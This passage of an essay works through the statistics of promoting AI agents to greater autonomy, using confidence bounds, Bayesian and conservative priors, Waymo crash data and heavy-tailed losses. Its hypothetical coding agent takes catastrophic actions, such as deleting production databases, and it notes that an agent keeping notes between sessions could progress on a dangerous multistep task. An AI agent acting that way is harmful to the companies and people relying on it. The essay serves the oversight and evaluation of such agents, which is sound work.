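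If none of the 1,000 agents could cause a catastrophe, all would have clean records and the company would be right every time. The probability that a particular agent is safe therefore depends on what the agents were like before the test. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what is known before the data are seen with what is known afterward. Before the test, the company knows that its method has at most a 5% chance of error, but once it has a particular agent's clean record, the method alone does not give the probability that this agent is safe.

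The 1.8% bound is the edge of what the data allow, not an estimate of the failure rate. The rate that best fits 167 patients without an event is zero. Winkler and colleagues question whether a doctor choosing between the two dyes should use either number. Zero is too optimistic after so few patients, and 1.8% is probably far too high.

### The thresholds of real promotion rules

Several promotion rules specify how much evidence they require, so we can calculate the bound a perfect record would give. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a readiness score from measures of trust, stability and risk. In its baseline setting, an agent moves up after its score exceeds the top of its current level by a margin in three consecutive observations. The paper lets each company decide which actions a level permits.

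*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes giving autonomy in stages to agents that help release software. An agent gets narrow autonomy once its proposals match the reviewers' decisions 90% of the time over 50 actions. It gets full autonomy, under continuous audit and with a kill switch, after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* covers agents that manage cloud infrastructure. By default, the software approves an agent's requests automatically after 50 executions if its recent diagnoses were at least 92% accurate. The top level requires 100 executions and 97% accuracy.

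The table assumes that every counted action or observation was an independent trial and that none was catastrophic.

| Promotion rule | Clean actions | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* | 3 | 63% |
| Tanchum's protocol | 12 | 22% |
| AWS, full access | 50 | 5.8% |
| AIP, automatic approval | 50 | 5.8% |
| Baqar and colleagues, full autonomy | 100 | 2.95% |
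| AIP, top level | 100 | 2.95% |

None of these records is enough to tell agent B from an agent that never fails, because B gets through 100 actions without a catastrophe 95% of the time.

Some of the rules also count something other than catastrophes. Under AIP, a person grades whether the agent diagnosed the problem correctly, separately from deciding whether to let the action run. Baqar and colleagues tolerate five failed deployments in 100, and any of those could do serious damage without breaking a written policy.

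These designs also have safeguards other than the count. An administrator using AIP's software can require human approval for a particular resource no matter how good the agent's record is. Baqar and colleagues require human approval for destructive operations during an incident, and their policy engine blocks any release with a critical security flaw.

If a rule counts time instead of actions, the bound depends on how much the agent does. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an agent can reach the highest level after eight weeks without a critical incident. An agent that takes 10 actions per working day will have taken 400 by then, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the rate of critical incidents per action. An agent that takes 1,000 a day will have taken 40,000, which gives a bound of 0.0075%. The less active agent can therefore meet the time requirement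 with a hundredth of the evidence, although both must also pass security tests and get approval from a risk committee.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) takes the more principled approach of starting from the failure rate that the company can tolerate in an action class and using the exact formula to calculate how long the clean run must be. A tolerance of 0.5%, for example, requires 598 actions. The paper also points out that if a reviewer has been rejecting the agent's dangerous proposals, a run of approved actions reflects the work of both, but after promotion the agent works without the reviewer. A company that wants a bound for the agent alone must therefore count dangerous proposals as failures even when the reviewer stopped them.

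### Records that contain failures

When a record contains failures, statisticians use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose *n* actions included *k* failures. The upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur just 5% of the time:

Σ C(n,i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* actions failed. With no failures, only the term (1 − *p*)^*n* remains, and the formula becomes the one used to derive the rule of three. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound is valid. A higher true rate makes a small number of failures less likely, so if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing so few failures would be below 5%.

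After 1,000 actions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30% with no failures, 0.47% with one, 0.63% with two and 0.77% with three. To keep the bound at 0.3% after one failure, the company needs about 1,580 actions instead of 998. If the failure was a deleted production database, recovery is more urgent than recalculating the bound. The formula is more useful for dangerous proposals that a reviewer stopped, and for lesser failures that a company can tolerate long enough to count.

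*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same method for agents that learn by trial and error. It takes about 45 test episodes without a failure to show, with 90% confidence, that such an agent's failure rate is below 5%. The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted rate.

These formulas require the actual counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a published result of "0%" may be rounded. Four failures in 1,000 is 0.4%, which rounds to zero, but the bound is then 0.91%, three times the bound for a record with no failures. AI developers also count different things. The same paper describes an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of one task, an Anthropic result that counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and a Google report in which a challenge could have from 5 to 30 attempts.

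The unit being counted matters even when the counts are exact. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a disclosure that Anthropic's Claude 2 model gave 4 of 328 test prompts a response rated more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were rated more harmful than the refusal, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. The same problem will arise if a company counts actions in one report and whole sessions in another.

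### From one action to ten thousand

A low failure rate per action can still make a catastrophe likely over time. How likely depends on exposure, the number of future actions over which a failure could occur. If an agent takes *N* more actions, the expected number of catastrophes is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

After 1,000 actions without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is 0.299%. An agent with that rate would cause about 30 catastrophes in its next 10,000 actions, and its chance of causing none would be about one in ten trillion. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record doesn't rule out 0.299% at 95% confidence.

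Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of any catastrophe, even if the true rate is as high as the bound. It can then allow one unsupervised action for every 58.4 clean actions on record (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95). After 1,000 clean actions, it could allow 17 unsupervised ones. To allow 10,000, it would first need 584,000 clean actions. If the agent instead takes as many further actions as it has already taken, the chance of a catastrophe is 95% if the true rate equals the bound.

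A permitted failure rate per action can therefore sound much stricter than it is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by expected use in the same way. It notes that language models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures once many people use them.

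The formula assumes that a single action can cause a catastrophe, but some catastrophes take several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a published test of a dangerous four-step task, in which the agent made ten attempts at each step and failed all forty. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The agent could make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed.

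The difference arises because an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. If each step succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*^4 for the first agent and (*Bp*)^4/24 for the second, which grows much faster with *B*. An agent that saves files or notes between sessions may be able to keep its progress. A company would need to know whether its agent can do this before deciding how long to let it run alone, and it can't learn that from the forty failures.

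### How much evidence a clean test carries

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests, in which evaluators send a language model prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. The main risk is false certification, or passing a system whose true failure rate exceeds the permitted rate. If the test requires zero failures, a system with true failure rate *p* passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

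A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would give no harmful responses 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts, and 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. If the model responds harmfully to one prompt in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur assumes these rates for the calculation, so the results describe what each test could establish, not how safe any model is.

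Kaur also calculates how far a result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.001 or 0.0005, and the evaluator considers both equally likely. A clean result on 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance at the higher rate and a 77.1% chance at the lower one, so it should reduce the evaluator's probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Exactly one harmful response in 520 is 1.54 times as likely at the higher rate, so it should raise that probability from 50% to about 61%.

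We can express both shifts in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result carries 0.375 bits of evidence and the single harmful response 0.625. The coding agent's 1,000 clean actions favor agent A, which never fails, over agent B by about 0.72 bits.

For common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a result with exactly one failure. When one candidate rate is half the other, the two results are equally strong if the higher rate is about 0.69/*n* for *n* prompts, or 0.13% for 520 prompts, and the clean result is stronger above that. In deciding between rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on those 520 prompts carries 3.78 bits of evidence and shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful responses, so seeing none is surprising. So a clean record of a few hundred actions can be good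 evidence about misdirected emails or broken builds even when it is poor evidence about deleted databases.

At the 1% rate, a single harmful response carries 2.77 bits, but it also favors the lower rate, because one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. The comparison is therefore between two favorable results. One failure carries so little evidence at low rates in this example because both hypotheses allow for harm and differ only by a factor of two. A single catastrophe would be enough to distinguish agent A from agent B. Kaur makes a related distinction between how often a system causes a certain harm and whether it can cause it at all. One reproduced failure can show that the system is capable of the harm, while a clean test provides almost no evidence that it isn't.

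How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards deploying an unsafe system as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want a clean test to shift the odds by a factor of 100. The test needs 915 prompts to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Catastrophic actions require more prompts both because they are so harmful and because they are rare.

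### Many agents and repeated attempts

The bounds also assume that the company tests one agent once, for a length chosen in advance. Suppose it instead tests 1,000 agents, each of which takes a catastrophic action once in 100 actions on average, and promotes those that complete 100 actions without a catastrophe. Since 0.99^100 is 0.366, about 366 agents pass. They are no safer than the ones that failed, and about 232 of them will have a catastrophe in their next 100 actions. The rule of three still holds for each of them, because its bound after 100 clean actions is 2.95%, which is above their true rate of 1%. But someone who sees only the 366 perfect records could easily conclude that those agents are unusually safe.

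A company can run into the same problem with a single product. Suppose it tries 20 versions of an agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and takes 299 actions without a failure as evidence that a version's rate is lower. Each version has only a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the company will choose that one. Keeping a separate tally for each of 20 action classes also creates 20 chances for error.

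The standard correction is to divide the 5% by the number of agents or versions tested. For 20 versions, the rule becomes roughly 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the clean run must be twice as long. For 1,000 agents, it becomes 9.9/*n*. The required length grows fairly slowly with the number of candidates, but the correction works only if the company knows how many there were, and a customer who sees only the successful version usually doesn't know.

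Restarting the count after a failure causes a bigger problem, because an agent that may try again indefinitely will eventually pass a test of any length. The average number of actions it takes to complete *n* clean ones in a row is:

(1/(1 − p)^n − 1)/p

An agent that fails once in 100 actions takes 173 actions on average to complete 100 in a row without a failure. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* uses a baseline of three good observations in a row, which an agent that does well half the time reaches after only 14 observations on average. Agent B needs 5,990 actions in a row without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on its catastrophe rate down to the true rate of one in 2,000. If the count restarts after each catastrophe, Agent B completes such a run after about 38,000 actions and 19 catastrophes on average.

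Nobody would promote an agent that had destroyed 19 databases, but someone might promote one whose dangerous proposals a reviewer had refused, since refused proposals do no damage and may not alarm anyone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* resets the count of approved actions to zero after a rejection. When the agent qualifies, the count therefore includes only actions that a person approved, and the earlier rejections no longer affect the result.

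Rolling windows can work like restarts too. Under the AWS rule, a bad action drops out of the score after 50 more actions. AIP measures accuracy over the last 50 graded requests and never reduces an agent's total number of executions, so a demoted agent can regain its level by improving its recent accuracy alone. Weber and Taneja check for promotion in each new window of outputs. If a window contains 100 outputs, an agent that makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of its outputs has a 37% chance of a clean window and a 90% chance of at least one clean window in the first five. Under their rule, a person must still authorize the promotion and could ask about the earlier windows.

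Extending a test after a disappointing result weakens it. *CORE-RL* recommends collecting more data only when early results suggest that the agent can still pass, which saves effort. But suppose a company requires 998 actions without a failure to conclude that an agent's failure rate is below 0.3%. If it sees exactly one failure, it extends the test to 1,580 actions and passes the agent if there are no more. An agent whose true rate is 0.3% passes the first stage 5% of the time and the extension another 2.6%, so the chance of wrongly passing it rises to 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a rule chosen after seeing the data needs its own calibration.

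The company can avoid most of this by keeping the whole history and calculating the Clopper-Pearson bound from it. An agent that fails once in 100 actions needs about 1,919 actions, with about 19 failures, to produce a clean run of 299. The last 299 actions alone give a bound just under 1%, which is below the agent's true failure rate, while the full record gives about 1.45%.

Developers have a good reason to start the record again after they fix the cause of a failure, because the old failures came from a different system. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a completed analysis of the cause and a verified fix before an agent can reach the Alliance's two highest levels. But the earlier successes also came from the old system, so a company that discards the failures should also discard the successes and calculate the bound only from actions the agent took after the fix.

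## How prior knowledge changes the conclusion

The rule of three uses only the record, so it can't give the probability that a particular agent is safe. Bayesian statistics can, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution representing what someone believed about the failure rate before seeing the record. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of getting the record at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

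Suppose three managers know that the coding agent is either A, which never takes a catastrophic action, or B, which has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one. At first, they put the probability of B at 50%, 90% and 1%. After 1,000 actions without a catastrophe, the first manager should lower that probability to 0.61/(1 + 0.61), or 38%, the second to 85%, and the third to 0.6%. They still disagree almost as much as they did before.

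### The rule of succession

Real failure rates aren't limited to two values. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what follows if every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial also succeeds is:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule of succession amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 1,000 clean actions, it gives a 1,001/1,002 chance that the next is also clean, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe.

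The same reasoning gives the chance that the next *m* actions are all clean, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 clean actions, the chance of 10,000 more is 1,001/11,001, or 9%. Few companies would accept that chance, though it is far better than the one in ten trillion for an agent whose rate equals the rule-of-three bound, because the posterior also includes much lower rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived a version for software that runs continuously. They assumed that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ and treated all values of λ as equally likely beforehand. After a period *t*₀ without a failure, the posterior density of λ is *t*₀ × e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further period *t*, which is e^(−λ*t*), over that density gives:

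chance of surviving a further t = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with requirements such as the one for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, a system would first need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

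### Starting with the belief one hoped to prove

Engineers know how they built the system, and that knowledge ought to count. Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked how confident an engineer would have to be beforehand for a short test to be enough. In their example, the system should have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test without one. One prior that gives the required result puts the chance of lasting a million hours at 45.8% before the test, and another puts it at 49.9%. With the first prior, the test raised the engineer's confidence by about four percentage points.

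The chance of lasting another million hours after a clean thousand is the prior chance of lasting 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of lasting 1,000. So a clean test can multiply the engineer's confidence by at most 1 divided by the chance they had given the system of passing. The more they expected it to pass, the less a pass can raise their confidence. With the first prior, they had given it about a 92% chance, so the factor is at most 1.09.

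Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this that the engineer "must initially believe it was a 10⁶ system", which is slightly too strong. Suppose the engineer thinks the system has a 50% chance of failing in its first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of lasting a million. This is a reasonable view of software that is either badly broken or very good. If the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will last a million doubles to 50%. A faulty configuration in an AI agent may also show up early, so a thousand clean actions are useful for ruling that out. But the engineer's initial 25% belief in a million hours had to come from something other than the test.

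### Priors chosen for convenience

People often pick a Beta distribution as the prior because the update is easy. If the prior for the failure rate is Beta(*a*,*b*), the posterior after *n* clean actions is Beta(*a*,*b* + *n*). The uniform prior behind the rule of succession is Beta(1,1). Another standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5,0.5). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that some regulatory guidance suggests this prior. A statistician who wanted even less influence from the prior might try Beta(0.1,0.1).

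All three priors have an average failure rate of one half, and they add the equivalent of 2, 1 and 0.2 imaginary actions, respectively. These additions should have a negligible effect against a thousand real actions. The results for the coding agent's clean record are as follows.

| Prior | 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate | Chance of 10,000 more clean actions | Chance that the rate is below one in a million |
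|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.30% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 0.19% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Beta(0.1,0.1) | 0.058% | 79% | 53% |

A manager using the last prior could report that the agent is more likely than not to have a catastrophe rate below one in a million, after watching it take only a thousand actions. (The Beta(2,2) that Tanchum's protocol starts from would put the chance of 10,000 more clean actions below 1%.)

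The choice of prior makes almost no difference to the agent's estimated rejection rate. With 30 rejections in 1,000 actions, the three priors give average estimates of 3.09%, 3.05% and 3.01%, because thirty events are enough to outweigh any of them. With no events, the data rule out high rates but can't distinguish among low ones, so the answer depends on the shape of the prior near zero. Beta(0.1,0.1) has a tall spike there. By using it, the manager assumed without deciding to, before the agent had done anything, that there was a 13% chance its rate was below one in a million.

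The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it implies an even chance that more than half of the agent's actions are catastrophic. That is implausible for a product on sale, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own ignorance prior is rather unrealistic. The 9% is therefore probably too pessimistic for most agents, but a better estimate requires knowledge about the agent.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

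An assessor rarely knows enough to specify a full prior distribution, but may be able to defend one statement about it. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software that protects the reactor. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident of the stricter figure could safely treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when that is justified.

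The assessor first states one belief, for example 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, agent B's rate. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst answer to the question at hand, here the probability that the system fails on the next demand. Before any testing, the worst prior assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% to certain failure. The probability of failure is then about 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. Similarly, to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 without testing, an assessor must be 99.91% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which is more confidence than most experts could defend.

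Testing helps because a system that always fails can't produce a clean record, so in the worst-case prior, the 1% must now sit at a failure rate that could have survived the test. The worst-case probability of failure falls from 1.05% to 0.057% after 50 clean demands, and to 0.0504% after 1,000. However long the record, it can't fall below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, because the assessor never claimed anything better. To go lower, the assessor must state another belief, such as a chance that the system has no fault at all. If that chance is 90% and the assessor states no other belief, 1,000 clean demands bring the worst case down to about 1 in 25,000.

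A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the figure for the next demand to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the correct worst case for a long run. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the coding agent's catastrophe rate is at most one in a million. Before the agent has a record, the worst-case chance that it completes 10,000 actions without a catastrophe is 89%. After 1,000 clean actions, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives 92%.

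In that calculation, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on an agent that fails about once in 4,000 actions. Such an agent would probably pass a test of 1,000 actions and probably fail in the next 10,000. This is the worst case because a much worse agent would have failed the test, and a much better one would be fairly safe afterward. Nearly all of the 92% comes from the assessor's initial belief. If the assessor is only 50% confident of the one-in-a-million rate, the same record raises the worst case from 50% to 59%.

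### How many miles a prior is worth

Self-driving cars are the best-known application. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher.

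Zhao and colleagues redid the calculation for an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars are 100 times safer than that. Let ε be the hoped-for rate (1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles), *p* the rate to be ruled out (1.09 per 100 million), and θ the assessor's confidence in ε. The least favorable prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is:

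θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the hoped-for rate (θ = 90%) reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The two methods agree when θ is about 49%.

Kalra and Paddock's 95% is a confidence level and Zhao and colleagues' is a probability, but the comparison still shows how much driving one stated belief can replace. It also shows how much deaths can increase the driving required. Suppose 43 people die, the number expected if the death rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. Showing that the cars are that good then takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method and 79 billion by the conservative one, even with θ at 90%. The conservative method requires more because the deaths are strong evidence against the belief that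 the cars are 100 times safer, and the assessor has stated no other belief to use instead.

The same formula applies to the coding agent. To be 95% confident that its catastrophe rate is below B's 1 in 2,000, an assessor with no prior needs about 6,000 clean actions. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is at most one in a million needs about 1,500, and one who is only 10% confident of that needs about 10,300.

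### What driverless cars have since shown

For years, long accident-free driving records looked unattainable. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that people commonly call the amount of accident-free driving needed unaffordable. It cites a comparison, based on about 7 million miles driven by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which the cars had significantly fewer minor accidents than human drivers in some places.

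Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 180 crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. The 95% upper bound on the rate of these serious crashes is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21, so no plausible prior would reverse the result.

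Waymo chose the benchmarks, but independent research also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The rate of all reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind these figures, limits its conclusions to the vehicles it examined.

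Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and gives no separate comparison for them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so average drivers would have caused roughly three or four deaths over Waymo's mileage. Even if none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If one was fatal, the upper bound would be about 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. Waymo would need 27.5 billion miles without a death to show from mileage alone that its cars are 100 times safer than average.

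The national average may also be the wrong comparison, since it includes rural roads and highways, while Waymo's benchmark covers city streets without freeways. Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably kill people less often than human drivers do, but that expectation is a prior based on the assumption that fatal crashes mostly have the same causes as serious ones. A rare software fault that causes no injuries before it causes a death would be an exception.

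### Where a strong prior for an agent could come from

A strong prior is easiest to justify for a simple safeguard that engineers can check. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars with a separate safety system that uses no machine learning and does little more than stop the vehicle. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that an expert can sensibly say a simple, well-checked system has some chance of being free of faults. It is much harder to defend the claim that a complicated system certainly has faults but will fail less than once in a million uses.

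For the coding agent, the safeguard might be an account without permission to delete production tables. The agent could then destroy the database only through a hole in the permissions. If the company audits 200 similar accounts and finds such a hole in four, it can reasonably start out about 98% confident that the next account has none. Because this confidence is based on the account, it would be the same for agents A and B. It also covers only the harm that the permissions prevent, so it gives no reason to expect that the agent won't email customer records to a stranger.

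A developer's reputation is weaker evidence. If a development method has produced ten extremely reliable systems in ten attempts, Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession and get 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next system falls short. Few methods have a documented run of ten. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was collecting basic data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false. They also rejected a single fixed limit for all software, because a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system allow much better evidence than an air traffic control network does.

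A falling rejection rate can be a misleading source of prior knowledge about an agent's safety. Companies that run supervised road tests of self-driving cars count disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a decline in disengagements as proof of safety. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and drivers miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. Drivers also pay less attention as the car improves, so disengagements can fall both because the car is better and because the driver is less alert. All of these problems also apply to a person approving an agent's actions.

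A company could use the failure rate of similar agents as its prior, but it must first decide which agents are similar. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class. Suppose the same model causes one catastrophe per million actions across all its users, but one per 20,000 among users who give it access to a production database. The first class implies a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next 10,000 actions, and the second implies 39%. A third class, companies with the same tools and instructions, might be the most relevant but contain only two members.

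Littlewood and Strigini noted that past software products can support a forecast about a new one only if it belongs to the same population, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. The problem is worse for general-purpose agents, since the same model may edit code and negotiate with suppliers. Driving conditions also vary from city to city, but driverless cars all do one job and share a common unit, the mile driven, for which agents have no agreed equivalent.

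Despite this objection, priors can still be useful for some agents. An agent that only issues refunds of up to $100 has a fairly obvious reference class, and a company that runs thousands of such agents could estimate their failure rate well. Where several classes are defensible, a cautious company can use the one with the worst record. It should also write down its prior before looking at the agent's own actions, because otherwise it may count the same clean record twice, once in the prior and again in the update.

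Reasonable people will disagree about what to assume at the start about an agent with broad powers, and the disagreement matters more as the target gets stricter. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is below one in a million. Under the conservative method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million needs about 755,000 clean actions, while a colleague who starts out only 10% confident of this needs about 5.2 million. At 1,000 actions per working day, the first would finish the review after three years and the second after about 21.

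## When a few events carry most of the harm

A bound on the catastrophe rate counts every catastrophe as one event, however much harm it does. Each of Agent B's catastrophes cost $2 million, but the harm from real mistakes varies much more. One wrong command may waste ten minutes, and another may destroy a year of records. Expected harm therefore also depends on how the harm per mistake is distributed.

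### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe along with many of its relatives. If θ is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. The smaller it is, the heavier the tail.

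Suppose an agent's costly mistakes follow this distribution, with a minimum loss of $100 and α = 1.1. The average loss is then αθ/(α − 1), or $1,100. Losses ten times as large are 10^1.1, or about 12.6, times as rare, so mistakes costing $1,000 to $10,000 contribute 10/12.6, or 79%, as much expected harm as those costing $100 to $1,000. Each further tenfold band contributes 79% as much as the one before it. Because the contributions shrink so slowly, mistakes costing more than $1 million account for about 40% of the expected harm, even though only one mistake in 25,000 is that large.

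If α is exactly 1, every band contributes the same amount, and because there is no largest band, the mean is infinite. If α is below 1, each band contributes more than the one before, so the mean is again infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, so it is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. When the mean is infinite, each loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses never settles, because longer records keep bringing in losses large enough to raise it.

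We can also work out how much of the expected harm comes from the worst mistakes. A fraction *q* of losses exceed θ*q*^(−1/α), and the average loss above any level is α/(α − 1) times that level. Multiplying these two quantities by *q* and dividing by the overall mean gives the worst fraction's share of the harm:

share = q^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.1, the worst thousandth of mistakes, those costing more than about $53,000, carry 53% of the expected harm. At α = 1.5 they carry 10%, and at α = 2 about 3%. In an exponential distribution, where each extra dollar of loss reduces the probability by a constant factor, the worst fraction *q* of mistakes carries a share *q*(1 − ln *q*) of the expected harm, so the worst thousandth carry 0.8%.

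### Why short records look cheap

In the Pareto example, the average mistake costs $1,100, but half of all mistakes cost less than $188 and 93% cost less than the average. If a company records 100 mistakes, there is a 90% chance that none of them is among the costliest thousandth of all mistakes. Records without any of those mistakes have an average loss of about $513, less than half the true average.

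Longer records help little. With α = 1.1, the recorded average has a 93% chance of falling below the true average when the record contains one mistake, and that chance only falls toward 1/α, or 91%, as the record grows. The shortfall also shrinks slowly. Halving the typical error takes 2,048 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for data with finite variance.

A success count can't show any of this, because it doesn't include the size of each loss. Suppose two coding agents each make a costly mistake in 3% of their actions, and these mistakes cost $1,100 on average. The first agent's losses follow an exponential distribution and the second's follow the Pareto distribution. Their success rates are identical, but one in 25,000 of the second agent's mistakes costs more than $1 million, while the first agent will practically never make such a mistake.

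Recording the dollar losses may not help. After 100 mistakes, the first agent's average loss will probably be within about $200 of $1,100, while the second agent's will probably be much lower. A manager who compares the two averages is therefore likely to promote the second agent, which could bankrupt the company.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for events larger than most of those on record, and sometimes larger than all of them. It fits a distribution to only the large losses.

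The block maxima method divides the record into equal periods, such as months, and keeps the largest loss from each. As the periods get longer, the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, can approach only three basic shapes. For Pareto-like losses it approaches the Fréchet distribution:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−x^(−α))

This method wastes data. Five years of records give only 60 monthly maxima, and if two disasters happen in the same month, only the larger one is counted.

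The alternative is to choose a high threshold and keep every loss above it. The amounts by which losses exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

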